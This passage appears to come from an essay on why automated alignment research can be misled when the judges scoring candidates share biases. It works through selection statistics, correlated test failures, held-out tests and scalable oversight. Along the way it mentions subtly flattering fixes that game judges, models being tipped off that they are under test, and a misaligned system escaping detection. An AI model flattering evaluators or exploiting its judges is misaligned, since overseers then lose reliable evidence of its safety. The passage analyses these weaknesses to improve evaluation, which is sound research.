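All these guarantees concern the judges' average verdict. If the judges consistently approve a certain kind of harmful reply, and the winner produces such replies, fresh judgments will still confirm it, its interval will be narrow, and no serious failures will be recorded. Model judges have such biases, and human judges can too.

In their paper on automated alignment, Bowkis and colleagues argue that systematic human error is hard to avoid in much alignment research. Researchers usually can't observe whether an advanced system would do serious harm, so they have to judge how much evidence an experiment provides about that, and their judgments can be wrong in the same direction. AI agents may also make mistakes that reviewers don't expect. For example, an agent might name a file "scheming_test.py" and reveal to the model that it is being tested.

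Several pieces of evidence can also share one mistake. Bowkis and colleagues describe ten papers that each suggest a new model is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how models behave. Suppose each of ten tests would miss a dangerous model 30% of the time. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about 6 in a million. That chance rises to just over 10% if there is also a 10% chance that a shared assumption is false and makes every test useless.

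Searching more candidates makes a bias shared by the judges more dangerous. The formula for the winner's curse also applies to this bias, with e replaced by the standard deviation of the bias across candidates. Collecting more judgments doesn't reduce it. If true quality and bias both have a standard deviation of 4 points, the judges overrate the winner by about 5 points with 16 candidates and 6.4 with 50. The winner's true quality rises by the same 1.4 points, so a larger search still helps in this case.

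Searching over more candidates can do harm when judges overrate a few of them much more than the rest. Suppose one in a hundred proposed fixes for sycophancy produces flattery so subtle that judges pass 85% of its replies when only 50% are good. Judges assess every other fix correctly and pass at most 75% of its replies. A search over 16 fixes has a 15% chance of including a flattering one. The chance is 39% for 50 fixes and 89% for 221, the number of methods that Anthropic's automated researchers proposed for sycophancy. Once the search includes such a fix, collecting more judgments makes it more likely to be selected.

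### Ways to check the judges

One reply is to wait for outcomes that don't depend on the judges' first impressions. Someone who liked the advice on a business plan can report three months later whether it worked. Such outcomes are slow to arrive, noisy, and affected by many other things. They also help only when a mistake would be tolerable. Bowkis and colleagues credit repeated testing with correcting mistaken theories in physics, but point out that a misaligned system could cause a catastrophe before anyone discovers the error in its safety assessment. This objection applies much less to a small trial of a new system prompt than to the release of a far more capable model.

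A developer can also withhold a test from the search and use it only on the finalist, as Anthropic did with its automated researchers. Such a test can expose a fix that exploits a particular benchmark or rubric. It should use a different kind of evidence, such as checkable facts instead of user ratings, because a test scored by the same judges would repeat their mistakes. The test also becomes less informative with use, because a developer who tries a second finalist after the first one fails has begun to select on it.

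The remaining option is to improve the judges' information. Bowkis and colleagues suggest training judges, pointing them to the important decisions in a long piece of work, and having them deliberate in a structured way, but they expect these measures not to be enough for the hardest questions. Scalable oversight methods such as debate, in which AI systems argue opposite sides before a judge, are meant to break a hard question into easier ones. But some of the smaller questions still require judgment, and existing methods don't provide a way to combine answers whose errors are related.

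Researchers can test such methods on questions that an expert can answer but the judges can't, or on research problems whose results the AI system hasn't seen. A developer can similarly measure how often the judges miss serious failures by having experts plant some among the outputs. If the judges catch only half of them, 300 judgments without a reported failure rule out a true failure rate of 2% or more, rather than 1% or more. This assumes that real failures are as easy to notice as the planted ones.
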